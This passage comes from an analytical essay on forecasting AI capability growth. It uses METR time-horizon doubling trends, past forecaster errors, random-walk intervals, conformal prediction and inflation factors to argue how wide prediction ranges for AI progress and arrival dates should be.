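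At seven times the old rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years did before, which is more than occurred from 2022 through 2025. A forecaster with those four years of steady data would therefore have made a confident forecast that was wrong, like the cost forecasters who missed a change of trend.

The data come from one company and measure predictions of its own code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure does not capture much of what makes models capable. So it is uncertain how much of the surprise in mathematics came from this acceleration, but both suggest faster progress than the earlier trend implied.

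### Narrow ranges or a lean towards slow progress

The record suggests that forecasters' ranges were too narrow and their forecasts too low, but the evidence that they were too low is clearer. The outcome was above the forecast for 12 of the 14 capability forecasts with a known median or an equivalent probability: three of four in Steinhardt's first round, all four in the tournament, four of five in the AI Digest survey, and the panel's programming question. If each outcome were equally likely to be above or below the forecast, 12 or more would be above about once in 150 tries.

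Many of these outcomes share a cause, however. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and the same few models set records on several benchmarks. The outcomes may amount to only three separate surprises: the jump in language models' abilities in 2022 and 2023, the arrival of models that reason at length in late 2024, and the acceleration of 2026. Three surprises would all go the same way by chance one time in four. Forecasters therefore probably tend to underestimate AI progress, but they don't underestimate everything connected with AI, since they overestimated public concern and the number of research papers.

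The direction of the error also depends on who is forecasting. General panels have mostly underestimated progress, while the *AI 2027* team overestimated it for 2025. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, but her time horizon forecast for 2026 was too low, so correcting it for the 2025 errors would have made it worse. Kaack and colleagues found the same problem with most energy forecasts.

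The evidence of narrow ranges comes mainly from Hypermind, whose software limited how wide a range could be, and from the revenue question. The tournament's ranges were centred too low but were wide enough to contain nearly every AI outcome, and the AI Digest ranges for benchmarks contained the outcome almost exactly as often as they were meant to. In both Hypermind's misses and the revenue forecasts, the outcome was usually above the top of the range. Widening both ends equally would have used half of the extra width to cover slow progress that didn't happen.

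## How wide intervals for AI should be

A forecaster who wants a wider range for an AI forecast can calculate one from the trend's history, multiply an existing range by a factor from another field, or apply the errors of past forecasts to the new one. These methods give very different widths for the same forecast.

### A capability forecast

GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of about one work week, or 40 hours, and Faisal reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If this trend continues, the horizon will double 3.3 times in the next 12 months, to about 400 hours, or ten work weeks. After 36 months it will have doubled ten times, to about 41,000 hours, or 20 work years of 2,000 hours each.

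The simplest interval includes only the errors in the fitted trend. METR's estimate for a single model is usually uncertain by a factor of two either way, which is one doubling. ErnestScribbler's reanalyses changed the doubling time by less than 10%, and a 10% error in the growth rate amounts to 0.33 doublings over 12 months and 1.0 over 36. If we treat both figures as 95% ranges and combine them as independent errors, the interval extends √(1² + 0.33²) = 1.05 doublings either way at 12 months and √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 at 36.

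The random-walk formula instead uses how much the growth rate has varied from year to year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Together with the latest figure of 3.6 months, these give 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year. The standard deviation of these three numbers, K, is 0.68. For a forecast h years ahead from three past changes, the standard error is K√(h + h²/3), which is 0.79 doublings at one year and 1.67 at three. With so little data, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, which is 3.4 doublings at one year and 7.2 at three.

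The table centres every interval on the latest trend to make the widths comparable. The formula would normally use the average of the three growth rates, which gives a lower central forecast of about 250 hours at 12 months.

| Method | Doublings either way, 12 months | Range at 12 months | Doublings either way, 36 months | Range at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend alone | 1.05 | 5 to 21 work weeks | 1.4 | 8 to 55 work years |
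| Fitted trend, inflated by 2 | 2.1 | 2 to 43 work weeks | 2.8 | 3 to 145 work years |
| Fitted trend, inflated by 4 | 4.2 | 22 hours to 4 work years | 5.7 | 20 work weeks to 1,000 work years |
| Random walk with three past changes | 3.4 | 1 work week to 2 work years | 7.2 | 7 work weeks to 3,000 work years |

The range from the fitted trend alone is clearly too narrow. Poleg, who tracks METR's results, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days for all models and 129 days for those since 2023. From the same starting point, those rates give 36-month forecasts of 1.1 and 7 work years. Both are below the 95% interval, so choosing a different stretch of the same data is enough to put the forecast outside it.

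The choice of curve matters too, because an interval around an exponential trend allows for neither a ceiling nor further acceleration. METR fits an exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's time horizon.

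The past year provides one rough test. When Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The simplest interval around that figure would have run from about 10 to 40 hours, and the eventual estimate for GPT-6 Astra was at its upper edge. An interval twice as wide would have contained the estimate comfortably. Cotra had raised her median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up. If her distribution was Normal in logs, her 95% range extended about a factor of three either way, so she had already added much of the extra width by judgment.

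At three years, the random walk gives a wider range than inflation by 4, because an error in the estimated growth rate builds up every year. Even this range may be too narrow. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, intervals needed to be about 1.4 times as wide as the simple formula gave. Here that would mean ten doublings either way, with a lower end of 40 hours, or no progress in three years. The three growth rates are also averages that leave out variation within each year. But the rates rose each year, so part of what the formula treats as random variation may be steady acceleration.

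Past growth in time horizons is also an imperfect guide because some early doublings probably required less improvement than later ones. In 2023 and 2024, models' time horizons passed through the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty changes little with task length.

The upper ends of the 36-month ranges should not be taken literally. METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Few single tasks would take 1,000 work years, and researchers would run out of ways to measure a model long before it reached that level.

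### A date forecast

Suppose a target, such as AI that can replace programmers, is six doublings away, and a forecaster thinks each doubling will take 4 to 6 months. The forecaster would then expect the target in 24 to 36 months.

To widen the range of 24 to 36 months in logs, the forecaster first finds its centre, √(24 × 36) = 29.4 months. Each end is a factor of 1.22 from the centre. Doubling the width squares that factor to give 1.5, and quadrupling the width raises the factor to the fourth power to give 2.25. The table treats the original range as a 90% range and assumes that the logs of arrival times are Normal.

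| Range | Months until arrival | Counted from December 2026 | Chance of arrival within 18 months | Chance of arrival after 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 24 to 36 | December 2028 to December 2029 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Doubled | 20 to 44 | August 2028 to August 2030 | 2% | 2% |
| Quadrupled | 13 to 66 | January 2028 to June 2032 | 16% | 16% |

The late end of the range moves further because the time to reach the target is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the target arrives 15 months early, but if it is half as fast, the target arrives 29 months late. Widening the range on a linear scale of months would ignore this asymmetry. It would also give impossible dates for large factors, since a range six times as wide would begin before today.

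Doubt about a forecast of advanced AI is a reason to widen its range in both directions, as the last two columns show. Anyone who doubts the forecast enough to quadruple its range has to accept a 16% chance of arrival within a year and a half, which the original forecast practically ruled out. Many people conclude from the poor record of AI forecasts that advanced AI must be far away, but doubt supports a later date only when there is a specific reason to expect delay, such as government limits on training or a skill that the trend doesn't measure.

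The range of 4 to 6 months for the doubling time is a good example of one that needs widening. It implies that a target six doublings away will arrive in 24 to 36 months. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which moves arrival from 33 months to 24, three quarters of the range's width. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland also cut his estimate, to 4.5 months. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is outside the range and implies arrival in under 22 months, which the doubled range includes.

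A different kind of evidence also suggests doubling. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The top of that range is 2.3 times the bottom, close to the ratio of 44 months to 20. The estimate is for one company, and for overall progress rather than time horizons. But if experts with access to internal data are this unsure of the present speed, a forecaster can't reasonably claim to know the speed over the next three years to within 20%.

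The estimate also led Lifland and colleagues to change their dates. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human researchers before 2029. In November 2026 they all thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A range used for planning must also include delays that governments or companies choose.

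### When the target is uncertain too

The calculation so far assumes exactly six doublings, but forecasters disagree about how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers or researchers. Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or 6 to 10 months at the assumed speeds.

Suppose the target is between 4.2 and 8.5 doublings away, a factor of 1.41 either side of six. This means a time horizon somewhere between 19 work weeks and 7 work years. To combine this with the original uncertainty about speed, the forecaster squares the logs of the two factors, adds them and takes the square root:

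√((ln 1.41)² + (ln 1.22)²) = 0.40

This is a factor of 1.5 either way, so uncertainty about the target has the same effect as doubling the original range. If the forecaster also doubles the range for speed, the result is about 17 to 50 months.

Even this may be optimistic. Lifland's 2025 range for the required horizon, one month to 1,200 years, spans nearly 14 doublings. The target is also further away than the 50% horizon suggests if AI can replace programmers only when it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implied an 80% horizon one-tenth as long as the 50% horizon, and a gap of that size would add 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 20 months.

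An error in the present level has a similar effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) corrects for noisy human task times with a cut of about 30%, which would add half a doubling to the distance. The largest cut METR considers possible, 60%, would add 1.3 doublings. Newer measurements may not be better in this respect, since Faisal reports that most human times in METR's latest set of tasks are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their assessment that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

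### Conformal prediction

In its simplest form, conformal prediction works like the G7 economic forecasts. The analyst ranks past errors from smallest to largest, picks one, and sets the range at the new forecast plus or minus that error. For a 90% range from n errors, the analyst picks the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors, this is the 18th. A 95% range would use the 19th, which is the largest.

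The method guarantees that the range will contain the new outcome with a probability of at least 90%, and at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1) if no two errors are tied. This holds even if the errors have heavy tails and the forecasting model is bad, though the ranges will then be wide. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. With 19 past errors, the new error will therefore exceed all of them one time in 20.

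The guarantee applies to the average over many forecasts, not to each type of forecast. Ranges that contain the actual score for 90% of all benchmarks might miss it for most new benchmarks, where scores can jump suddenly.

For yearly growth in time horizons, there are only three errors to rank. Suppose a forecaster had always predicted that the next year's growth would match the most recent rate, starting from the historical doubling time of about 210 days that ryan_greenblatt gives. The errors would have been 0.2 doublings in 2024, 0.7 in 2025 and 0.6 in 2026. The widest range they allow uses the largest error and has a nominal coverage of only 75%. For the next 12 months, that range is 2.6 to 4.1 doublings, which would bring the time horizon to between 6 and 17 work weeks. A 95% range would need 19 yearly errors, which the forecaster would not have until 2042.

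All three forecasts were also too low, which makes exchangeability doubtful. If progress keeps accelerating, later errors will tend to be larger than earlier ones, so the newest error is the most likely to be the largest. Collecting errors from 50 benchmarks instead of one doesn't solve this. If 2026 was an unusually fast year for all of them, 50 errors from 2025 would still have produced ranges that were too narrow, because they all come from one year.

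An adaptive version, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, changes the width after each result. The analyst keeps a working miss rate, a, and updates it after every forecast:

new a = old a + step × (target miss rate − result)

The result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.5. After one miss, the analyst moves from a 90% range to a 94.5% range, and after two misses in a row, to a 99% range. A third miss in a row takes the working rate below zero, which makes the next range infinitely wide.

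The adaptive method has a guarantee that doesn't require exchangeability. With these settings, the share of misses over n forecasts will differ from 10% by at most 19/n, however the trend behaves. This guarantee is strong for someone who forecasts every day but nearly worthless for someone who forecasts once a year, because it takes 380 forecasts to guarantee a difference of at most five percentage points.

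Suppose an analyst has 19 small past errors, then the trend breaks and every new error is much larger. Both the ordinary and the adaptive method miss on the first forecast after the break. The adaptive method then uses the largest error on record, so it misses only once. The ordinary method misses a second time before its 90% range includes an error of the new size. The arrival of human-level AI will have only one outcome, so a forecaster can't use a miss to widen the range for a later forecast.

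### Correcting the centre

Widening a forecast's range does not fix a forecast that is centred in the wrong place. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as those for the companies' own work. Faisal gives Naam's figures for that work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

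A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Even when widened by a factor of 4, the 12-month range extends only 4.2 doublings below the trend, so it would not reach the typical result on internal work. Lowering the forecast by five doublings would correct this without widening the range, and would delay a date forecast by about 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and if so, the growth rate needs correcting too. The comparison is imperfect because Naam's benchmark figures are converted from another index of AI ability, not measured directly, and critics have suggested that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone.

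Forecasts of benchmark results, by contrast, have mostly been too low. The three yearly forecasts of time horizon growth were too low by an average of 0.5 doublings. Adding this to the latest trend would raise the 12-month forecast from 10 work weeks to nearly 15. The case for this correction is weak, since three errors in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. In energy forecasting, correcting for past bias usually made forecasts worse.

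Estimates of bias can also change quickly. By July 2026, AI Futures Project had used new data to raise its estimate of the pace of progress relative to *AI 2027* from 65% to about 75%. This revision shortened the expected time for a year of the scenario's progress from about 18 months to about 16.

A forecaster can respond to weak evidence of bias by widening one side of the interval more than the other. For benchmark results, most of the extra width should go on the fast side, where most of the surprises have been. Forecasts of practical work should start from measurements of practical work where these exist. If only benchmark data are available for such a forecast, more of the extra width should go on the slow side.

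### Do factors from physics and energy apply to AI?

Shlyakhter meant each inflation factor to come from relevant historical records. AI forecasters who borrow his factors, about 2 for physical measurements and 4 for population and energy projections, assume that errors in AI forecasts resemble errors in those measurements and projections.

Some evidence suggests that overconfidence carries over between fields. Shlyakhter found similar patterns in several kinds of physical measurement. He also traced successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime and found that the stated errors shrank as fast as the actual errors, so the actual errors stayed just as large relative to the stated ones. If physicists kept underestimating their errors even as their instruments improved, AI forecasters are probably prone to the same mistake. But the population and energy forecasters needed a widening factor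 twice as large as the physicists did, so the shared tendency doesn't by itself determine the size of the factor.

AI's own record is short, but it is more relevant. If errors were Normal, the coverage figures from the forecasting contests imply these factors:

| Forecast | Inflation factor needed |
|---|---|
| AI Digest, benchmarks one year ahead | 1.0 |
| Language models, numbers in the news | 1.3 to 1.9 |
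| AI Digest, company revenue one year ahead | 1.6 |
| Hypermind, benchmarks one and two years ahead | 2.4 |
| Hypermind, MATH score four years ahead | at least 5.6 |

The last figure is how much the upper half of the range would have had to grow to reach a single outcome. Both Hypermind figures may also be too high for forecasters whose software doesn't limit the width of their ranges.

These figures suggest that the factor depends more on how far ahead the forecast looks than on whether the subject is physics, energy or AI. The random-walk calculation also supports this, since its interval is 3.2 times as wide as the fitted trend's at 12 months and 5.1 times as wide at 36 months. But in Shlyakhter's energy data, one factor worked about equally well for forecasts three and seven years ahead, because the forecasters had already given wider ranges for longer periods. A single factor is therefore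 most suitable when the original range widens realistically with time, which the fitted trend's range does not do.

Factors borrowed from other fields are least reliable at very high confidence levels. Shlyakhter tested whether errors in physical measurements followed an exponential tail, and could not reject this at the 95% level, but only after limiting the data to deviations below four standard errors. He also considered curves with much heavier tails, such as the Cauchy curve (Student-t with ν = 1). Scaled as he proposed, the Cauchy curve implies a factor of 4.6 for 95% intervals, close to the 4.1 from his main model, but a factor of 17 instead of 5 for 99% intervals. Because two curves that nearly agree at 95% can differ this much at 99%, a factor from physics or energy cannot justify a 99% range for AI.

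### The cost of too much width

A forecast that AI will be able to complete tasks of somewhere between 20 work weeks and 1,000 work years gives a company or government almost nothing to plan with. The interval score penalizes forecasts for being wide as well as for missing the outcome. For a 95% range, each doubling between the low and high ends adds 1 to the penalty, and each doubling by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 40.

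For a 12-month forecast, widening the fitted trend's range by a factor of 2 adds 2.1 to the penalty. This is worthwhile if outcomes would otherwise fall one doubling outside the range at least once in every 19 forecasts, which seems likely given how often the growth rate has changed. Increasing the factor from 2 to 4 adds another 4.2, and is worthwhile only if outcomes would fall one doubling outside the already widened range about once in every nine or ten forecasts. There is little evidence yet that 12-month forecasts would miss that often.

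Forecasting more often is a better way to get narrow ranges. With the same three growth rates, the random-walk formula gives a 95% range of about a factor of 3 either way at three months, compared with a factor of 10 at 12 months. This assumes that changes within a year behave like changes between years. A forecaster who updates every three months can act on each narrow range in turn, but this helps only with decisions that can wait.

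Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several scenarios instead of planning around one date, as military planners do when they prepare for an attack they consider unlikely. They also suggest choosing observable triggers in advance. For example, governments should revise plans that assume a long wait if AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. AI's time horizon is about one work week, so a two-week project is one doubling away, which is already within METR's usual margin of a factor of two either way. Some preparations have to begin before any trigger is met. For those, the chance of early arrival matters more than the whole range, and a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

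### Choosing a method and a factor

The methods that are easiest to use tend to fail when the trend changes, and the methods that adapt to such changes need more past outcomes than AI forecasters have.

| Method | Data needed | Record on outcomes not used to set the range | When the trend breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend alone | One past series | Too narrow for most of 1,001 series in a forecasting contest | Usually misses, and more old data make this worse |
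| Random walk | A few yearly changes | 95% ranges would have held about 88% of outcomes for 53 technologies | Copes better when the range is based on few data |
| Conformal prediction or past errors | At least 19 similar errors for a 95% range | Close to the promised coverage for US economic forecasts, slightly low for yearly deaths | Misses until large errors enter the record |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Hundreds of outcomes | Guaranteed miss rate over the long run, but AI forecasts are too few to test it | Widens after the first miss |
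| Fixed inflation factor | A record from similar forecasts | A factor of 4 would have been too small for US energy scenarios from 2003 to 2014 | Helps only if the break fits inside the wider range |
| Pooling forecasters' probabilities | Several forecasters who disagree | Five pooling methods all improved calibration on earlier experiments | Fails if everyone relies on the same trend |

For benchmark scores up to a year ahead, a careful forecaster who already allows for a change in the trend may not need to widen their range, as in the AI Digest survey. A range that comes only from a fitted trend should be about twice as wide. The evidence for this factor is moderately good, because the forecasting contests, the changes in doubling time and the 2026 result all support a factor near two. Ranges for scores with a maximum of 100% should be widened on the log-odds scale, so that they can't exceed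 it. Doubling a range of 80 to 95% on that scale gives about 65 to 98%.

Intervals for company revenue one year ahead seem to need widening by a factor of between 1.5 and 2 on a log scale. This is little more than a guess, because it rests on a single year in which revenue grew much faster than expected.

Capability forecasts three years ahead should use the random-walk interval, or one near five times the width of the fitted trend's interval. The factor of five is weakly supported because it depends on three growth rates and one four-year benchmark forecast. The claim that a factor of 2 is too small at this distance is much safer. If the unexplained fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss marks a lasting break in the trend, even the wider interval may be too narrow. Progress at twice the pace for all three years would add ten doublings to the forecast, and the random-walk interval allows for seven.

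For dates, a forecaster should at least double the range for the speed of progress and then add uncertainty about the target. In the example, this turns 24 to 36 months into about 17 to 50. Quadrupling the range gives 13 to 66 months, which is useful for checking whether a plan would still work after a larger surprise, but no record of resolved AI forecasts shows that this is a 90% range. Forecasters who have already allowed for different speeds and targets, as Lifland did in 2025, should not multiply their ranges again without evidence that they are still too narrow.
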